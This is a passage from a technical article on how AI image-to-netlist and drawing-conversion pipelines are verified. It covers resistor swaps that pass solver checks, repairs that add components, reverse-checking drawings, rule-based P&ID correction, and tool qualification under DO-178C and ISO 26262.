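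4. **The requested quantity:** the solver tries to derive the kind of expression the question asks for.

If a check fails, the VLM receives the error message and tries again, with a limit of three generations. Once a netlist passes, the model plans the calculation and a library of 28 tools does the algebra.

Xiao and colleagues tested this on 5,020 problems, 1,376 of which ask for a transfer function, the relation between a circuit's input and output. They tried seven models on the transfer functions and removed parts of the system for two of them:

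| Model (July 2026) | Model alone | Full system | Without the four checks | Without the algebra tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 23.4% | 82.9% | 75.0% | 20.5% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 7.3% | 49.9% | 31.3% | 4.2% |

The checks produced useful gains of about 8 points for Gemini and 19 for GLM. The algebra tools made a much larger difference, so most of the jump from 23.4% to 82.9% does not reflect better reading. The models working alone also had their reasoning set to minimal, which put them at a disadvantage in a task that takes many steps of algebra.

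Xiao and colleagues removed the four checks only as a group, so their results don't show whether the solver catches more than a simple syntax check would. A syntax check finds badly written netlists, which is a different problem from misread drawings.

Across the seven models, the full system averaged about 80% on circuits of resistors, capacitors and inductors, but only 40% on small-signal circuit models, which suggests that the checks are weak there. Small-signal models contain sources whose output depends on a voltage or current elsewhere in the circuit, and Xiao and colleagues note that they are highly sensitive to polarity and to which terminal is which. If a converter reverses the two terminals that control such a source, the source's output changes sign, but the equations usually still have a solution.

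### A solvable circuit with the wrong voltage

A voltage divider shows the problem in its simplest form. It has two resistors in series across a supply, and its output is the voltage at the point between them. Suppose a drawing has a 12 V supply, with 10 kΩ above the output and 4.7 kΩ below it. The current that flows into the midpoint must also flow out, so

(12 − V)/R₁ = V/R₂,

where R₁ is the upper resistor, R₂ the lower one and V the output. Rearranging gives V = 12R₂/(R₁ + R₂), or 3.84 V.

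If the converter reads both values correctly but swaps them, the same formula gives 8.16 V. The swapped netlist has correct syntax, a ground, a source and a unique solution, so it passes all four checks. Checking the power consumption wouldn't help either, because the supply current is 0.82 mA in both cases. In a network of ten resistors with different values, the solver would accept all 45 possible swaps of two values.

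This error is plausible, since SINA made a similar one when it swapped the labels R1 and R2. A check needs another fact from the drawing to catch it. A note giving the expected output as 3.84 V would reveal the swap. So would a chip on the output with a maximum input of 5 V, if the software has access to that limit. Without such a fact, a person or program has to look at the two resistors again.

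### Repairs that satisfy the solver

A failed check can also lead to a bad repair. AutoVSR's prompt for fixing netlists lists remedies for common errors, such as "Add resistor to ground" for a node with no path to ground.

Suppose the divider's output also runs through a 1 kΩ resistor to a test point, and the converter misses the wire between the output and that resistor. The resistor and the test point then have no path to ground, so their voltage is undefined and the solvability check fails. Adding a resistor from the test point to ground makes the equations solvable, and the netlist passes. But the netlist still lacks the original wire, includes a resistor that isn't in the drawing, and puts the test point at 0 V instead of 3.84 V.

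The model has a chance to avoid this, because the prompt includes the original schematic along with the netlist, and an instruction to make fixes that match the circuit. But the prompt also includes an instruction to apply the fix in the error message, and the two instructions conflict whenever the real fault is a missed wire. Xiao and colleagues don't report how often their system added parts that weren't in the picture.

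Adding a resistor is sometimes reasonable. If a drawing has two capacitors in series, the node between them has no path to ground for a steady current. The drawing is correct, but engineers often add a very large resistor so that a simulator can find a solution. A pipeline can allow for this by keeping one netlist that records only what the drawing shows and a copy for the simulator with every addition marked.

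AutoVSR's second check, which requires a source, causes a similar problem. Many textbook drawings show a filter with open input terminals and no source. A faithful netlist of such a drawing would fail the check, so the converter has to add a source to pass. The added source is harmless for deriving a formula, but a parts list made from the same netlist would include a component that isn't in the drawing.

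### Drawing a circuit and reading it back

Checking is much easier in the opposite direction, from netlist to drawing, because the netlist is exact. *Weave* (Gulgonul, 2026) describes a program that turns a netlist into a schematic for the circuit simulator LTspice. The program places the components, routes the wires, then converts the drawing back into a netlist and compares it with the original.

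To read the drawing, the program puts wire ends, labels and component pins that share coordinates into one group. Each group is a net, a set of points that are electrically joined. The divider has three nets:

- the supply's positive terminal and the top of R₁
- the bottom of R₁ and the top of R₂
- the bottom of R₂ and the supply's negative terminal

If the drawing is missing the wire between the resistors, the middle net splits in two and the comparison fails. Weave accepts a drawing only if every net matches. Otherwise, it tries simpler layouts and keeps the first one that passes.

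Weave produced a matching drawing for all 117 circuits in a public test set. It did the same for 3,060 (88.4%) of 3,460 demonstration circuits from the chipmaker Analog Devices. Another 285 drawings had faulty connections, which the check reported, and the remaining 115 circuits failed to convert. Gulgonul also deleted a wire from a finished drawing and changed a net in an input netlist, and the check detected both changes.

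The 285 reported failures are as encouraging for a checker as the successes, because the program detected that those drawings were wrong. But the check has two gaps. According to the paper, it compares connections but not component values, so the divider with swapped values would pass. Weave's drawing and reading steps also presumably share its built-in table of pin positions for 5,093 symbols, so a wrong entry would affect both and the comparison would still succeed. Having LTspice export a netlist from the finished drawing would close the second gap.

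*AMSchem* (November 2026) also checks its schematics against the source netlist. Every element in its drawings is linked to an item in the netlist, so the software can trace a fault to particular objects and repair only those. It accepts a repair only if the fault is gone and the connections still match the source. AutoVSR does not require its repairs to meet the second condition.

An image-to-netlist converter can't apply the same condition, because its source is a picture, and extracting a list of connections from that picture is the step in doubt. Running the converter's netlist through Weave would prove only that the new drawing matches the netlist, including any mistakes in it. Comparing the new drawing with the scan doesn't establish whether the netlist is correct either, because one circuit can have many correct layouts. Translation validation has the same limit.

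A company could still use Weave for testing by drawing its own netlists with it, giving the pictures to a converter and comparing the result with the originals, connection by connection and value by value. It could then plant errors in correct netlists, such as a missing wire, two swapped values or a reversed polarity, and count how many each check catches. That would supply the figures missing from AutoVSR's results. The pictures would be much cleaner than old scans, so the converter's error rate would be a best case.

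### Two readers and a list of parts

SINA checks its object detector against GPT-4o, which separately lists the types of component it detects and the number of each. According to Aldowaish and colleagues, the software turns the level of agreement into a confidence score and flags any mismatch for the user.

The detector needs some checking. On 75 schematics with more than 1,000 components in total, including scans and hand-drawn sketches, the January 2026 version found 99% of the components, but 6% of its detections were wrong. An average schematic has about 13 components, so if errors are independent, the detector misses at least one component in roughly one schematic in eight.

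Comparing component counts by type catches more errors than comparing totals, and would have exposed GPT-4o's faulty comparator netlist. But it doesn't check connections, values or labels. For example, both readers would count two resistors and one source in the divider even if the resistor values were swapped.

Aldowaish and colleagues don't report how many errors the comparison catches or how many false alarms it raises. A weak second reader could cause many false alarms. The comparison also comes before GPT-4o writes the final netlist, so it can't catch a mistake made in that step.

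A Microsoft pipeline for electrical drawings uses OCR to check a model's output. In *Extracting BOMs from Electrical Drawings with AI*, jihyeseo (2026) of Microsoft describes using GPT-5.4 to list the parts in each electrical cabinet, or panel. GPT-5.4 sometimes invented panel names, so the software keeps a name only if it matches OCR text from the page. To allow for OCR mistakes, it also accepts a name of the same length that differs by one character.

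That tolerance is risky for names that differ by only one character. If the page has a panel called LV 2 and GPT-5.4 outputs a nonexistent LV 3, the software will match it to LV 2 in the OCR text and keep the wrong name. A safer rule would allow only known confusions, such as O for 0, and send other near matches to a person.

In April 2026, the pipeline correctly extracted 277 of 294 parts from 53 panels, or 94.2%. The post gives a total of 346 extracted parts but doesn't explain the other 69. If some of those were duplicates or parts that weren't in the drawings, the 94.2% doesn't reflect those errors. Accuracy was 88.8% before an expert reviewed the errors and the prompts were revised in response. The revision and the later test apparently used the same four pages, so accuracy may be lower on new drawings.

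### Plant rules and missing valves

Engineers have many rules about what a process plant should contain, and software can apply them to the graph of a P&ID. Schulze Balhorn, Seijsener and colleagues (2026) wrote 33 such rules in *Rule-Based Autocorrection of Piping and Instrumentation Diagrams (P&IDs) on Graphs*. Under one rule, a pump's discharge line should have a check valve, which stops fluid from flowing backwards into the pump.

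Each rule is a small graph with instructions for changing it. The software searches the plant's graph for a matching pattern, such as a pump whose pipe leads straight to the next component. If a rule adds a missing part, such as a check valve, the software also searches for the corrected pattern so that it doesn't add a second one. If the valve is missing, the software replaces the direct connection with a check valve that has a pipe on each side.

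The researchers tried five rules on a demonstration drawing with 33 nodes and 36 edges. The software took 0.016 seconds to find every pattern the rules described, and the researchers report an accuracy of 100%. That figure shows that the pattern search works, but not that five rules are enough. The researchers point out that the drawing also lacked isolation valves around its vessel and heat exchangers, which none of the rules covered. They also found that the order of corrections matters, because one can affect where the next belongs.

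The drawing was a DEXPI file, so there was no image to misread. Schulze Balhorn and colleagues want to apply the method to digitised images too. If a rule then failed because a check valve was missing, the converter could have overlooked the valve, or the drafter might never have drawn it.

In an invented example, 980 of 1,000 pumps are drawn with a check valve, and the converter misses 3% of those valves. The rule flags about 49 pumps, 29 because the converter missed the valve and 20 because the drawing has none. If the software inserts a valve at every flagged pump, it fixes the 29 conversion errors but invents 20 valves. Someone planning maintenance at an existing plant could then rely on a valve that isn't there.

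For a converter, the rule is therefore more useful as a reason to check the drawing than as an instruction to change the graph. In the researchers' design, an engineer already reviews the corrections, and each rule has an explanation and a label marking it as mandatory, a suggestion or only something to consider. A pipeline that reads scans would need one more field to record whether someone has confirmed the fault on the original sheet.

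Rules are much less useful as a check if the converter has already used them, as it did in the best version of the P&ID experiment by Zhu and colleagues. A checker with the same rules would tend to approve the converter's output, even where the real drawing departs from normal practice.

### Compliance checks on a CAD file

A system that starts from the CAD file doesn't need to read pixels, but its checks can still fail. Ma and colleagues tested their vector-to-graph system on 60 cases from a regional power utility's schematics, each with 10 to 20 slightly altered versions. The system had to check whether each drawing followed rules about labels, grounding and wiring.

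One rule concerns current transformers, which measure the current in a power line. The transformer's secondary circuit must connect to ground at exactly one point. A language model turns the written rule into a command that names a part of the graph and a checking function. The function then counts the ground symbols in that part:

g = number of ground nodes.

The circuit complies if g, the number of grounds, is 1. If g is 0, the ground is missing, and if g is 2 or more, the circuit has too many grounds. Other functions check whether parts of the graph connect and whether labels match across a connection.

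The researchers compared six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without the system. These are the averages:

| Type of rule (models from 2024 and 2025) | Image only | With graph and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal labels | 6% | 67% |
| Grounding | 17% | 44% |
| Wiring | 13% | 33% |
| All | 12% | 47% |

When a language model judged the graph directly instead of using the checking functions, the overall score was about 28%. Exact checks therefore helped considerably, but more than half the results were still wrong with them. The language model helps build the graph and chooses which part to examine, so a function can give an exact answer about an incorrect graph or the wrong part of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 70% with the system, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B reached 10%.

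The figures are also coarse, because the paper scores each model as right or wrong on only ten tasks. The 47% figure represents 28 correct results out of 60. GPT-5 improved from 50% to 60% by solving three tasks it had previously failed and failing two it had previously solved. The scoring was also lenient, because a model got credit for a rotated drawing if it was right in either orientation.

No model passed the open-circuit task, with or without the system. A wire missed during conversion looks the same as a broken connection. Even a working check could only have reported a gap in the graph, and someone would have to look at the CAD file to learn whether the drafter left the gap or the software failed to join two lines that almost touch.

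### Arithmetic outside the language model

In *AI-assisted auditing review of mechanical engineering drawings* (August 2026), Chen and Cheng propose dividing the work more strictly. In their design, software that reads a drawing must record each value's location, unit and uncertainty. A language model may find relevant clauses in a standard and suggest how to express them as rules, but experts approve the rules, and an ordinary program does the comparisons and unit conversions.

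Their worked example comes from a drawing of a connecting rod. The drawing gives a range for the diameter of a hole, a range for the pin that fits in it and a range for the clearance between them:

| Quantity (in the drawing's units) | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Hole | 55.070 | 55.090 |
| Pin | 54.992 | 55.000 |
| Stated clearance | 0.070 | 0.098 |

The smallest clearance is the smallest hole minus the largest pin, or 55.070 − 55.000 = 0.070. The largest is 55.090 − 54.992 = 0.098. Both match the drawing. When Chen and Cheng changed the stated maximum to 0.099, the calculation showed the mismatch.

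This test can detect a change of one in the last digit because the drawing gives the same information twice. If a converter misread any one of the six numbers, one of the two subtractions would fail. A person would then have to look at the drawing to find the cause, as with other arithmetic rules. The check would miss an error that shifted the hole and the pin by the same amount.

Many dimensions have no redundant counterpart to check them against. Chen and Cheng searched 742 drawings for connecting rods, found four distinct sources and could use only one for this example. That is far too few to estimate how common redundant dimensions are, but a company could count them in its own drawings before relying on this kind of check.

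They also describe when the software should not decide whether something is an error. One parts list has rows numbered 63, 62, 60 and 59. Row 61 may be missing by mistake, or the company may have withdrawn that part. The software should request the numbering policy and revision history instead of reporting an error. A converter's output needs the same caution, and the converter may also have dropped a row that is on the drawing.

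Chen and Cheng haven't built the complete system, so they have no error rate for it. They typed in the values for their examples by hand. Keeping arithmetic out of the language model prevents arithmetic mistakes, but the program will still calculate with a misread number.

### When safety standards require a check

Aircraft and car makers had to decide how far to trust software tools long before language models existed. Under their standards, engineers assess whether a fault in a tool could affect the product and whether another step would catch it.

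In aviation, the main software standard is DO-178C, and its companion DO-330 covers tools. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts both as a way to show compliance, according to its *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). A tool must be qualified, or shown to be fit for a particular use, when it replaces, reduces or automates a step that the standard requires and nobody verifies its output, as the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) explains. The Forum is a user group of the bodies behind the standards, and its paper is educational, not official policy.

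The required tool qualification level (TQL) depends on what the tool could do wrong and on how critical the software is, from level A, the most critical, to level D:

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when its result also justifies dropping other safeguards | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
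| Miss an error, with the other safeguards still in place | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 is the strictest, with 76 objectives. TQL-5 has 14 and requires no evidence about how the developer built the tool. The Forum's example of a TQL-1 tool is a program that generates level A source code from diagrams when nobody reviews the code against them. Such a program is close to an image converter.

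If a converter reads a scanned table of limits for an engine controller and the values go straight into level A software, the converter would, by the same reasoning, need TQL-1. A company that rents the converter from a cloud provider would probably struggle to get the evidence about how the converter was developed. If an engineer independently verifies every value against the scan, the converter needs no qualification.

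A company could also have a second program do the comparison. Because that program could miss an error but not introduce one, it would need only TQL-4 or TQL-5, depending on whether the company drops other safeguards because of it. Qualifying the checker may be much easier than qualifying the converter. The company would still have to show that the checker works, and a checker prone to the same mistakes as the converter would be a poor choice.

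The Forum notes that compilers usually need no qualification because tests of the finished software verify their output. This reasoning applies to a converter only if the tests are written from a source independent of its output. If the converter gets the engine limit wrong and the engineers take both the limit and the expected test result from the converted page, the software will pass its test with the wrong limit.

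Car makers use ISO 26262, whose part 8 covers confidence in software tools. Analog Devices summarises its two ratings. Tool impact is TI1 if there is a sound argument that a fault in the tool cannot affect safety, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if there is high confidence that something will prevent or detect a wrong output, TD2 for medium confidence and TD3 for anything less. Together they give a tool confidence level (TCL), which the software company itemis sets out as follows:

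| Could a fault affect safety? | Confidence that it would be prevented or detected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No (TI1) | Any | TCL 1, no qualification |
| Yes (TI2) | High (TD1) | TCL 1, no qualification |
| Yes (TI2) | Medium (TD2) | TCL 2, qualification required |
| Yes (TI2) | Low (TD3) | TCL 3, the most rigorous qualification |

If the 12 V divider were part of a car's battery monitor, a wrong output voltage could affect safety, so a converter that reads its schematic would rate TI2. A simulation that only checks whether the circuit can be solved won't catch the swapped resistors, so it can't justify TD1, the high rating for detection. Measuring the voltage on a finished board could justify TD1 if the expected 3.84 V comes from the original drawing. Having an engineer compare each value with the drawing could also justify it, but having a reviewer open one drawing in five could not.

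For tools that need qualification, ISO 26262 offers several methods, including a documented history of successful use and testing against the requirements of the task. A history of use is weak evidence for a converter whose vendor updates it every few months. The FAA circular calls for an impact analysis when a previously qualified tool or its operating environment changes. A company that relies on a hosted converter should therefore stay on one version or repeat its tests after every update.

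The questions in the FAA circular and the two standards still apply to AI tools, because a wrong value does the same damage whatever kind of program produced it. But the circular doesn't mention AI, and neither standard was written with language models in mind. A regulator may set further requirements for AI tools, so a company should agree its approach with the regulator before it builds a pipeline.

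The pressure vessel falls outside both standards, but it shows why a later step can't always replace checking the conversion. The vessel has to pass a pressure test before use, but if the company calculates the test pressure from the misread 1.3 MPa, it will test at only 1.69 MPa. Even at the correct 2.34 MPa, the simple formula gives a stress of about 248 MPa in the thin wall, slightly below the 260 MPa or so at which this grade of steel may start to deform permanently. The vessel could therefore pass its test and go into service with a wall 28% too thin.
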